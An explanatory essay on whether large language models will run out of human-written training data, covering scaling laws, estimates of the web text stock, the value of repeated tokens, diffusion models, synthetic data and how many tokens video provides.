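# Running out of training data: video, synthetic data and whether synthetic data generalises

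## The argument and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns grammar and facts from examples, mostly texts that people wrote and put on the internet. For more than a decade, developers have improved such models largely by increasing the size of the model, the amount of text and the computation used in training together. The amount of text in the world grows much more slowly than the computing power companies can buy, so researchers have asked when the supply of text will fall short and what might replace it. The two usual candidates are video and synthetic data, which is training data that a model, a program or a simulator produces, rather than recordings of people or the world.

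### Tokens, loss and pretraining

Before training begins, software cuts the text into tokens, which are short pieces from a fixed list. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) puts one token at about 0.8 English words, so a novel of 80,000 words is roughly 100,000 tokens. Developers can cut pictures and video in a similar way, with a patch of an image or a frame as the token.

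One passage yields many training examples, as Construction Physics explains in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026): the developer feeds the model part of the passage, has it predict the continuation, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to shrink the difference. Take the words "The capital of France is". The model assigns a probability to every token on its list, and the real text continues with "Paris". The loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

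loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t, given the tokens before it), for a text of T tokens.

If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum; at a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so lower is better for both. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Pretraining is the first and historically largest stage of training a model. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on about 300 billion tokens. The largest models are now trained on tens of trillions.

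### Why more computation calls for more data

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of training data and the computation used. Developers use it to choose the model size and amount of data for a fixed amount of computation. They can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text, and the loss is lowest somewhere in between. Training at that point is called compute-optimal.

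The best-known rule for finding it comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, often called the Chinchilla paper, and Villalobos and colleagues built their projection on it. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the computation C is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting the two together gives

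D = √(20 × C / 6).

Data should therefore grow with the square root of computation, so four times the computation calls for twice as many tokens and twice as many parameters. For a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly what outsiders estimate for GPT-4, the formula gives about 13 trillion tokens.

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a 2024 analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that the searchable web held about 30 times as much text as the largest training set then known. By the same arithmetic, training on all of that text would call for 30 times the parameters and therefore 900 times the computation. At the prevailing growth rate of fourfold a year, developers would reach that amount of computation in about five years.

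Many developers deliberately train a smaller model on more text than the optimal point calls for. A company with millions of users may prefer such a model because it is cheaper to run. This practice, called overtraining, raises the demand for data. At five times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, the same computation uses √5 (about 2.2) times as much data.

### What comes after pretraining

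Pretraining is convenient because there is a great deal of data and nobody has to think hard about which of it to include, as Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). In later training, developers instead choose particular tasks and shape the model's behaviour on them, increasingly through reinforcement learning. The model receives a problem, takes perhaps thousands of steps and produces a solution. A grader scores the solution, and the score becomes the training signal for every step that led to it. When the grader is a procedure that can check the answer, such as a unit test for software or a proof checker for mathematics, researchers call it a verifier and call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

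Reinforcement learning needs problems and a way of marking the answers, but no human-written solutions. The model trains on its own attempts, so these are also synthetic data. Developers have been shifting computation towards this kind of training. Sutskever thought they were already using more computation for it than for pretraining, though he based this on Twitter posts. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) makes the more cautious claim that the computation used for training after pretraining could soon match that used for pretraining itself.

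### The four premises

The argument that a shortage of text need not stop progress has four premises:

1. Developers will run out of new human-written text while they still have more computation to spend.
2. Video is plentiful, and what a model learns from it helps with other things.
3. Machines can make synthetic data without limit.
4. Models that train on synthetic data gain abilities that go beyond the data.

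People usually put forward one or two of these at a time. Epoch AI set out the whole sequence most fully in its 2024 analysis, which goes from a "data wall" for text to images and video, and then to synthetic data that developers could generate on demand. It was less sure of the last step than of the others, and left synthetic data out of its numerical projections because it found the evidence mixed. A year later, Epoch AI wrote that either video and images or synthetic data would be enough to keep scaling on trend until 2030, if either proved workable and worth the cost. It added that data might never become a bottleneck if synthetic data turned out to be "particularly generalisable".

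The argument depends mostly on that condition, which is premise 4. Video is also finite, so it can only postpone a shortage. Unlimited synthetic data would end the shortage permanently and make video unnecessary for increasing the amount of data, but only if models learn something from the synthetic data that they can use elsewhere.

### Whether text will run out

"Running out" is a slightly misleading phrase, since training does not use text up. Developers run out of text that their models have not yet seen. In a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Sutskever compared data to fossil fuel, spoke of "peak data" and said that "we have but one internet". The Decoder remarked in its report of the talk that files, unlike oil, can be copied. According to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*, Sutskever said that "pre-training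 as we know it will unquestionably end", because computation keeps growing and data does not.

A month later Elon Musk went further, saying that "the cumulative sum of human knowledge has been exhausted in AI training" and that this had happened "basically last year" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*). Taken literally, his claim is hard to reconcile with the published estimates. Villalobos and colleagues' estimates centre on 2028, and the largest training sets known in 2024 were a small fraction of the web. The claim is easier to defend if Musk meant only the best text, but he offered no measurement for either reading.

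Premise 1 would be false if developers could get much more text than the public web contains, or if models learned more from each token. Both are possible. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Some of that gain comes from better use of data, though they could not say how much. Developers could also avoid the problem if they no longer needed ever larger models. Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, suggested this to O'Brien (2024), in *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data*, pointing to models that specialise in particular tasks.

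A data shortage can affect smaller developers, or those working in other languages, years before it affects the largest companies working in English. Interconnects' *We aren't running out of training data* argues that the shortage is of open data, as owners begin to charge for access. Reddit's contracts reportedly cost about $60 million a year, which Google or OpenAI can pay but smaller companies can hardly afford. Chinese makes up just 1.3% of web content, according to Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, and the Chinese government now plans to build national datasets by 2028.

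### Whether video can help

Premise 2 combines a claim about quantity with a claim about transfer, which is improvement on one kind of task or data that comes from training on another. The premise fails if either claim is false. Researchers at Epoch AI have disagreed about quantity. Villalobos and colleagues, most of whom worked there, concluded that existing stocks of video and images were too small to prevent a bottleneck. A later analysis by the institute, published in 2024, suggested that images and video might each contribute about as much as text. Musk counted "every interesting video" among the material developers had already used.

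The case for transfer is that text leaves out information that video could supply. Researchers at Meta and New York University argue in *Beyond Language Modeling* that text is a lossy compression of reality. In their analogy, reported by The Decoder, language models have learned to describe the shadows on the wall of Plato's cave without seeing the objects that cast them. Even if they are right, training on video may not make a model better at writing programs or reasoning about contracts. In 2024, Epoch AI found too little research on transfer between kinds of data to settle the question. If video improved only a model's handling of video, it would still be valuable, but it would not ease the shortage of text.

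### Whether synthetic data has a limit

Producing enough synthetic text is the easy part. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. By comparison, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that ten million paid writers, each producing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, would write about 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

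So if premise 3 fails, it would be because synthetic data takes too much computation to produce or isn't good enough. Epoch AI considered a model that generates data for a new model trained with ten times as much computation. Having the generator reason step by step takes about ten times as much computation per output, and raises the output's quality to roughly that of a model trained with ten times the computation. On these assumptions, producing the data takes about as much computation as training the new model on it, so the total doubles. That is a large increase, but it would not rule out the approach. Epoch AI called the estimate very speculative, and had not yet seen anyone successfully use the technique to pretrain a leading model.

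People have disagreed for longer about the quality of synthetic data. In November 2023, *New synthetic data techniques could change the way AI models are trained* (Albergotti, 2023) described a field split between those who thought synthetic data would save the industry and those who expected model collapse, the loss of quality and variety when models learn from the output of earlier models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has expressed both optimism and doubt about synthetic data. In 2023 he said that developers should be all right once they got past the "synthetic data event horizon", the point at which a model is good enough to create good synthetic data. In May 2024 he told an audience at a United Nations event that it would be "very strange" if the best way to train a model were to generate "a quadrillion tokens of synthetic data and feed that back in". The two remarks are compatible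 because his later doubt concerned efficiency. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says OpenAI has enough data to train the next generation*, he wanted to know "how do you learn more from less data?"

Musk compared the process to a model that writes an essay and then grades it. The comparison is fair where nothing outside the model can judge the result, but it does not fit a program that has to pass a test, because the grade comes from running the program. Epoch AI based its hopes on this difference between producing an answer and checking it. A developer can generate many candidate answers, discard the bad ones and train on the rest. It is much less certain how far this works for essays, where another language model would have to be the judge.

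### Whether abilities go beyond the data

Some systems have learned without human examples. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned to prove theorems from 100 million machine-made examples. Both worked in domains with exact rules for checking results. Villalobos and colleagues considered synthetic data one of the most promising ways around the data shortage, but they found it unclear whether it would also be useful in areas where results are harder to check.

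Premise 4 would be false if models improved only on tasks that closely resembled the synthetic data. Epoch AI gives a reason to expect this, which is that a language model can generate only data that reflects the patterns it has already learned, and important abilities may lie outside those patterns. Epoch AI also replies that a generator can use more than the model, such as a verifier.

Sutskever worries about what the learner does with the data. He asked Patel to imagine two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Both men expected the second to have the better career. Sutskever said current models resemble the first student, because developers collect every existing competition problem and then create more. He also suspected that developers choose training tasks with published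 tests in mind, which would raise test scores more than usefulness. He has seen such training first-hand, but his analogy needs measurements to support it.

Measuring it requires some care about what "beyond the data" means. Suppose that a program writes arithmetic word problems ("A shop has 4 crates of 25 apples and sells 30. How many are left?"), and that a model trains on a million of them. Its success afterwards could reach any of four levels of generalisation:

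1. Unseen items from the same generator: the model solves new problems from the same program, with other names and numbers.
2. Natural items of the same task: it solves problems from a school book, where a person chose the wording and perhaps put in a detail that does not matter.
3. Harder or differently formatted items: it solves problems of ten steps when the program never went past four.
4. A different task: it gets better at planning a schedule, say fitting five meetings into three rooms when some people cannot attend in the morning.

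A model can pass the first test by learning the program's templates. That would not be enough for school-book problems, and longer problems from the program show whether the model has learned a method it can extend. The schedule problem shares almost nothing with the apple problems except general habits, such as keeping track of quantities and checking constraints. The levels are not strictly ordered, since a model might handle longer problems from the program and still struggle with a school book's phrasing. A correct answer also does not show by itself where the ability came from, because a model trained on much of the web has already seen many school books. The relevant measure is the gain over an otherwise identical model that did not train on the synthetic problems, on test questions that neither has seen.

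How far synthetic data must generalise for the argument to hold depends on what it has to replace. If the gains extend only to school-book problems and longer ones, developers can still make progress, but they must build a generator for every kind of work they care about. Sutskever has heard that all the companies already have teams producing new training environments for reinforcement learning. Developers didn't need a separate source of human text for each kind of work, because one large, unsorted collection taught models many things at once. For synthetic data to replace human text in that role, practice on the apple problem would have to help with the schedule.

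## How much human text is left and how far it can be reused

How soon developers will need a replacement for human text depends on how much of it is still unused and how much a model gains from training on the same text again. Villalobos and colleagues account for both with an "effective stock", which is all public text good enough to train on, multiplied by an allowance for repeated use. In their median estimate, the largest training set would reach the size of that stock in 2028.

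### Counting the text

The calculation starts from the number of pages in Google's index, estimated with a published method. It uses the average page length in Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion web pages and the source of most open training sets.

| Quantity | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 250 billion | 100 to 1,200 billion |
| Plain text per page | 7,000 bytes | 6,100 to 8,200 bytes |
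| Text per token | 4 bytes | 2 to 5 bytes |
| Share good enough for training | about 20% | 10 to 40% |
| Gain from repeated reading | about 4 times | 3 to 5 times |

For the last two rows Villalobos and colleagues give only ranges, and the central values here are the geometric midpoints.

The first three rows give 250 billion × 7,000 / 4, or about 440 trillion tokens. The paper simulated this calculation with values drawn from each range and got a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. Its median is probably higher because the ranges are lopsided. The true number of pages could be almost five times the central value or as little as 40% of it.

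Most of the uncertainty comes from that number. By the same method, Google's index hardly grew over a decade, even though people keep publishing pages. Villalobos and colleagues weighed this against the growth in internet users (2 to 4% a year) and the rate at which links stop working (2 to 16% a year), and settled on growth of 0 to 10% a year for the whole stock. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes the growth of web data as roughly linear, citing Common Crawl's statistics. Either way, the supply is almost fixed compared with demand, which more than doubles every year.

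Villalobos and colleagues also estimated the amount of text from the number of internet users instead of the number of web pages. Users uploaded somewhere between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. The researchers scaled that figure by the number of users in each year and added up the years to get about 3,100 trillion tokens. This total is an upper bound because it includes social media and private messages that no search engine lists. If developers could use all of it, the shortage would come about a year and a half later. The researchers thought this unlikely because it would gravely violate users' privacy, the average quality is probably lower, and the text is split among rival companies.

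Filtering for quality reduces the amount of usable text much more than limits on access do. In one of the experiments behind the 10 to 40% range, researchers got their best results after cutting the original Common Crawl text to a tenth by removing duplicates, junk and the less useful half of what remained. If 20% is usable, about 100 trillion tokens are left. Training on that text repeatedly raises the effective stock to about 400 trillion tokens, three quarters of which is repeated text.

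The team's views of what is usable have changed before. Villalobos and colleagues predicted in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They counted only about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half from the web and half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. The web then changed little, but other researchers found that carefully filtered web text could outperform curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. They also found that models could be trained on the same text several times without much harm, which raised it another two to five times.

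### From the stock to a date

In 2024 the largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens. Across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, the size of the training set grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. The time until it reaches the stock is therefore

t = ln(400 / 10) / ln(2.4) ≈ 4.2 years,

which leads to 2028. Because growth is exponential, large errors in the stock move the date only a little. Twice as much text would buy about nine and a half months. A stock of 100 trillion tokens, the lower end of the team's 90% interval, would last until the second half of 2026. A stock of 1,000 trillion, together with growth at the slow end of their range (a factor of 1.9 a year), would last until 2031. Their own 80% interval for the date runs from 2026 to 2032.

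The low case also applies to training without repetition. There are about 100 trillion tokens of usable text before any repetition, so a developer who used each only once would run out in 2026. The 2028 date assumes that developers will train on all the usable text about four times.

Villalobos and colleagues averaged the historical trend with a projection based on computing power. At the point where the two lines cross, a training run would use about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. For that much computation, the compute-optimal rule, D = √(20C/6), gives 408 trillion tokens and a model with about 20 trillion parameters. That computation is a thousand times the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. At fourfold growth a year, a thousandfold increase takes five years, so this calculation also gives 2028.

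If developers overtrain their models at five times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, the stock of text runs out about a year earlier, in 2027. At a hundred times the ratio, a developer needs ten times as much text for the same computation, and Villalobos and colleagues put the date at 2025. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, which is about ten times the optimal ratio for the version with 70 billion parameters and nearly a hundred times for the version with 8 billion. Using a simple model of revenue and cost, the team found that overtraining by up to a hundred times could be the most profitable policy, depending on how demand responds to better models. They based their main forecast on compute-optimal training because they were interested in the most capable models, which developers tend to overtrain less.

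A developer can also keep enlarging the model while the amount of text stays the same. By one estimate, with the dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, this could bring the same gains as another hundredfold increase in compute under compute-optimal training, before the gains level off. If compute grows fourfold a year, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years.

### The forecast and the disclosed training sets

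The trend implies training sets of 24 trillion tokens in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. For 2024, the largest disclosed figures in the forecast were 15 trillion for Llama 3 and 12 trillion for DBRX, a model from Databricks. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*), 50% more than the trend implies for that year. A training set would have to be 1.6 times the size of Qwen3's to reach the 2026 value.

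The comparison is only approximate, because a developer's total may include repeated or synthetic text. Alibaba's 36 trillion tokens are therefore an upper limit on the unique human text in its training set.

Figures for closed models are even weaker evidence. OpenAI and Google did not report how much text they used for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Villalobos and colleagues derived their suggested figure of 13 trillion tokens for each model from the compute-optimal rule, so it can't be used to test a forecast that depends partly on the same rule.

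The forecast also counts text whose owners don't let developers collect it. A site can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. It can also forbid collection in its terms of use or block crawlers outright. If such measures removed a quarter of the usable stock, the forecast date would come about four months earlier. Losing half would bring it forward by nine and a half months, and losing nearly 60% by a full year. The effect could be larger if the owners of the best text are the first to restrict access. Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, so the loss falls mainly on developers who respect it.

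### What a repeated token is worth

With so much of the effective stock made up of repeats, the forecast depends heavily on one set of experiments. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs (full passes through the data). They summed up the results in a formula for the effective amount of data D′:

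D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − exp(−R/R*)).

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of epochs. R* is a constant, estimated at about 15, that sets how fast repeats lose value. At that value, each further pass is worth roughly 6% less than the one before. D′ is the amount of unique text that would be worth as much as the repeated text. For four epochs, R is 3 and D′ is 3.7 × U, so four passes through a text are worth almost as much as four times as much unique text. Sixteen epochs are worth 10.5 × U, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16 × U.

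The largest comparison supports the first of these figures. A model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on 44 billion tokens for four epochs, and its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained on 178 billion tokens for one epoch. According to the formula, fewer than six epochs are enough for a fivefold gain, the most that Villalobos and colleagues allow.

Muennighoff and colleagues also tried using code to make up for a shortage of natural-language text. Mixing in Python doubled the effective number of training tokens, even on tests that contained only natural language. Text from one domain can therefore replace text from another, at least up to a point.

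The formula has a flaw that matters once repetition gets heavy. In it, further passes can become worthless but never harmful, whereas real models eventually overfit: they memorise details of the training text and get worse at predicting anything else. Muennighoff and colleagues knew that their formula underestimated the loss of such models, for example after 44 epochs, and expected that suitable training settings could prevent the damage. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put the damage into the formula. They trained hundreds of models and found that a simple extra term described the results much better:

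loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U.

The first three terms are the ordinary scaling law. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, the second term shrinks as the parameter count N grows, and the third shrinks as the total number of tokens D grows, repeats included. The last term is the penalty for repetition, with a fitted constant P. It rises with each repeat, and faster when a large model is trained on little unique text.

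The two formulas lead to different advice on how to use extra computation. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend increasing epochs slightly faster than parameters. Lovelace and colleagues find that beyond some point a larger model with fewer epochs does better. They tested this by training models with the parameter and epoch counts each formula gives. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the older formula gives 950 million parameters and seven epochs, and that model reached a perplexity of 19.3. A more detailed version of their own formula gives 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, and that model reached a lower perplexity of 17.7.

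Some of the disagreement about repetition comes from whether unique text is held fixed or grows with the model. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, showed this by varying model size, unique text and epochs separately. When every model had the same billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When unique text grew in proportion to model size, the best number for web pages stayed near 4 at every size. The claim that larger models tolerate less repetition is therefore true when unique text is fixed, but roughly false when it grows with the model.

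They also measured the value of a repeat directly. For each repeated run, they looked up how much fresh text the same model would have needed to reach the same loss, and divided the gain by the number of repeated tokens. A second epoch came out at 0.87 to 1.02 of fresh text. After eight epochs, the average repeated token was worth nothing, or less than nothing, to models that trained on 5 tokens per parameter, but still about 0.65 of a fresh one at 300 tokens per parameter. The number of epochs at which the average falls to one half is approximately

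2.7 × (D/N)^0.24.

The expression gives about five epochs at the compute-optimal ratio and ten at 300 tokens per parameter. Overtraining therefore lets developers reuse text more often, an effect the text forecast leaves out. At the ratio Meta used for the larger Llama 3 model, the expression also gives about ten epochs. That is a long extrapolation, because the largest model used to derive it had 361 million parameters and this Llama 3 model has 70 billion.

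Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, reached the opposite conclusion, that repeats lose effectiveness as tokens per parameter increase. They inferred this from a single law covering both scarce computation and scarce text. Chai and Xiong think the result comes from their method. Working backwards from a fitted curve to the value of a repeat magnifies small errors wherever the curve is flat, and when Chai and Xiong did the same with their own data, the trend disappeared. Chai and Xiong's direct measurements seem more reliable, although they come from small models without the settings that limit overfitting.

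The order of the repeats also matters. Showing a model each portion of the data many times in a row, instead of cycling through the whole dataset, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, a very large difference on this scale. Repetition does more harm with code than with prose. A small model that read the same code 16 times ended with a loss 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest, while one that read the same books 16 times did not get worse. Instead of repeating text verbatim, developers can have a model rephrase it between passes, though the rephrased text is already a kind of synthetic data.

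### Using more computation on the same text

Most of these experiments used standard training settings, which developers chose when they rarely repeated text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how much models could improve with better settings if the amount of text were fixed and computation unlimited. The question is practical because, by the figures they cite, web text grows by 3% a year while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text and trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, although the compute-optimal model for that amount of text has about 10 million.

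With the usual settings, more epochs and more parameters soon stopped helping, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. The remedy was weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step of training and so makes memorising harder. Developers normally set it to 0.1. The best value for the larger models was about 30 times higher, and with it the loss fell steadily with size:

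loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43, with N in billions of parameters.

By this curve, even an infinitely large model would not get below 3.43. Kim and colleagues then trained several models on the same text, each with a different random start and data order, and combined their predictions, a method called ensembling. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each already beat the limit for a single model of any size, possibly because each had picked up different features of the text.

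They estimate that the loss would fall to 3.17 if both the number of models and their size could grow without limit, compared with 3.75 for the best run with the usual settings. The usual settings would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. The headline figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation that extends one fitted curve to infinity and then fits a second curve through the results. The best ensemble they trained, of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched what the usual settings would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. The baseline already repeats its text as often as is useful, so this gain is in addition to the one from repetition. If training sets keep growing at their historical rate, a factor of 3.75 would postpone the shortage by a year and a half.

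Developers would need much more computation to achieve these gains. Even the single model with 1.4 billion parameters, whose gain was equivalent to having about twice as much text, is 140 times the compute-optimal size and was trained on its text eight times. This requires roughly 1,100 times the computation of a compute-optimal single pass, an increase that would take five years if computation grew fourfold a year. A company that has just run out of text could at first achieve only the gains that need less computation.

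Running an ensemble also takes a lot of compute, because every model in it has to process every request. Kim and colleagues avoided this with distillation. They had an ensemble of eight models write new text, mixed this with the original 200 million tokens and trained one small model on the mixture. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. A student model even outperformed its teacher when the teacher was a single model of the same size. The synthetic data helped even though it added no information from outside the original text.

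One of their experiments was closer to commercial practice. They further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model from Meta on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for a model trained on the full collection of 73 billion tokens. They describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. That is generous, because nearly 40% of the ensemble's improvement over training on the 4 billion tokens with the original settings came from processing fewer examples at a time, and the 73-billion-token model was trained without that change. High weight decay, which was very useful in training from scratch, did not help here.

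The result on weight decay has held up well. In Lovelace and colleagues' formula, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty for repetition by about 70%. The larger gains are less certain to carry over to a leading model. Kim and colleagues found similar gains at every amount of data they tested, up to 1.6 billion tokens, but the usable web is about 60,000 times larger.

### Predicting hidden words

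Other researchers have trained models to fill in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. A masked diffusion model receives a text with a random share of its tokens hidden, from almost none to all, and predicts the missing ones using the words on both sides. Each pass hides different tokens, so the model gets new prediction tasks from the same text.

Diffusion models need up to 16 times as much computation as next-token models to reach the same loss when both read their text only once. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) showed that diffusion can do better when text is scarce. The team trained 100 models of each kind on 25 to 100 million tokens, for up to 800 epochs. With 100 million tokens, the best next-token model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs and then overfitted. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after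 500 epochs and was still improving. The team also fitted the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues to both kinds of model, and found that R* was about 500 for diffusion and about 31 for next-token models. The second value is twice the original estimate of 15, which shows that such experiments give only a rough estimate of the constant.

With 100 million tokens, diffusion overtook next-token prediction at about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 16,000 times the compute-optimal amount for that much text. In their fit, this threshold grows as the amount of unique text to the power of 2.17, slightly faster than the compute-optimal amount does. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, used more text and found a result more favourable to diffusion. They trained a diffusion model and a next-token model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens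 of Python code for about 150 epochs, and the diffusion model overtook the other on programming tests. The fitted threshold would have required about 70 times as much computation. The threshold is therefore not settled, although the fit used loss on web text and this result used test scores on code. In a separate comparison, a diffusion model with 500 million unique tokens did about as well as a next-token model with 1.5 billion, and Ni and colleagues concluded that diffusion gets at least three times as much out of its data.

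Both teams, however, left weight decay at 0.1, which Kim and colleagues found far too low for next-token models on repeated text. Gao and colleagues tested whether that explained diffusion's advantage. They trained models with 600 million parameters on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs and averaged their scores on six tests. The plain next-token model scored 46.8 and the diffusion model 48.1. A next-token model with random tokens hidden in its input scored 48.0, so nearly all of diffusion's gain came from hiding tokens. With a weight decay of 0.5 and nothing hidden, the next-token model reached 50.0. It reached 51.3 with dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the units in some layers at each step.

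Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, using better settings for both kinds of model. With 100 million training tokens, 257 million parameters and the usual weight decay, the loss was 3.88 for next-token prediction and 3.60 for diffusion. Strong weight decay lowered these to 3.42 and 3.48. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, so the two are best treated as equal. Most of diffusion's reported advantage therefore seems to come from comparing it with next-token models that had too little weight decay.

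Studies still conflict on whether hiding tokens helps next-token models. Prabhudesai and colleagues had also tried it and saw no improvement, though they nearly matched diffusion by training a next-token model on each text in 16 different orders. Gao and colleagues found that hiding 10% of the tokens was too little to stop overfitting but 30% was enough. Differences in the amount of text and the length of training may explain the conflict, but neither team tested that.

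Hiding tokens during training lowers the loss further even when weight decay is already strong. Xu and colleagues trained next-token models on each text twice at every step, once intact and once with some tokens hidden. This takes more computation during training but none when the finished model is run. The loss fell for every model size they tried, from 3.347 to 3.317 for the largest, which had 1.4 billion parameters. They estimate that the gain matches that from having about 1.3 times as much unique text, an increase that takes a little under four months at the historical growth rate of training sets.

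## How much video there is, counted in tokens

Video is the first proposed replacement for text, and there seems to be an enormous amount of it, but it is difficult to find a common unit. Widely used schemes all give roughly the same number of tokens for a given text, while a minute of video can be two thousand tokens or more than a million, depending on how the developer processes it.

### From frames to tokens

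A video is a series of still pictures, called frames, usually at least 24 a second, with a soundtrack. To turn a video into tokens, a developer decides how many frames to keep, perhaps one a second. Software cuts each frame into a grid of small square patches, and a neural network called an encoder turns the patches into tokens. In one common design, the encoder has a fixed list of visual patterns and represents the frame as a sequence of entries from that list. A language model can then process and predict the sequence as it does text.

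An hour of video at one frame a second and 256 tokens a frame comes to 3,600 × 256, or about 920,000 tokens. If someone talks throughout at 150 words a minute, the speech amounts to 9,000 words, or about 11,000 tokens. The pictures therefore take about 80 times as many tokens as the words.

Epoch AI collected figures for several ways of encoding a picture in 2024. They change the total for the same hour a great deal:

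| Encoding | Tokens per frame | One hour at 1 frame a second | One hour at 24 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compact research encoder, 256 × 256 pixels | 32 | 115,000 | 2.8 million |
| OpenAI's charge for an image with GPT-4o, 512 × 512 pixels | 255 | 918,000 | 22 million |
| Chameleon, a model from Meta, 512 × 512 pixels | 1,024 | 3.7 million | 88 million |

Tokens also differ in how much information they carry. The compact encoder chooses each token from about 2,000 patterns, which takes 11 bits, while a text token is typically chosen from about 65,000 options, which takes 16 bits. Epoch AI therefore counted the encoder's 32 tokens as 32 × 11/16, or 22 text tokens.

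### Two estimates of the stock

To compare video with text, Villalobos and colleagues estimated how many text tokens an image is equivalent to. Earlier research had estimated that an image holds at least about three text tokens of information. Encoders often use hundreds, but many are probably redundant. The team took the geometric mean of the two extremes, about 30. People take a trillion or two photographs a year, so ten years of photographs come to a few hundred trillion tokens, and the paper lists 300 trillion. This counts every photograph taken, including those that never leave a phone.

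One published estimate of video tokens starts from YouTube, where users upload more than 500 hours of video every minute. That is nearly a trillion seconds a year, or 9.5 trillion over ten years. The estimate treats each second as one independent image. YouTube receives 7% of internet traffic, and the estimate assumes it also holds 7% of the video, so the YouTube figure is divided by 0.07. The published total is 1,350 trillion tokens.

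At 30 tokens a second, these steps give about 4,050 trillion tokens, three times the published total. That total requires 10 tokens a second, although Villalobos and colleagues repeat the value of 30 in their online summary. The lower value is not unreasonable in itself, since the paper notes that the useful information in a video may be mostly in the spoken words, which come to no more than 4 or 5 tokens a second.

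Villalobos and colleagues thought the stocks of video and images were too small to prevent a bottleneck, because the stock of video is of the same order of magnitude as that of web text. Epoch AI's later estimate was much lower. It counted 10 trillion seconds of video and 10 trillion images. At 22 tokens per second or image, that is 220 trillion tokens for each, and Epoch rounded the total to 400 trillion. It used this figure to suggest that video and images might each contribute as much as text, but 220 trillion is less than half of the 500 trillion tokens it estimated for the web.

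The two estimates differ mainly because they use the 7% figure differently. Villalobos and colleagues used it to multiply YouTube's video by 14, while Epoch AI used it to argue that the whole internet probably has not much more video than YouTube alone. A factor of 14 looks too high, since much of the other traffic goes to search engines and other sites with little video. But Epoch AI's total leaves almost no room for the video on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook.

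### Measuring YouTube

YouTube does not say how many videos it holds, so researchers estimate the number by trying random video identifiers, which are 11 characters long. Zuckerman (2023), in *How big is YouTube?*, compared the method to dialling random telephone numbers and counting how many people answer. Each attempt by his team tested about 32,000 identifiers, and about one attempt in 50,000 found a video, or one video for every 1.6 billion identifiers. From this rate they estimated that YouTube held 13.3 billion videos in December 2023.

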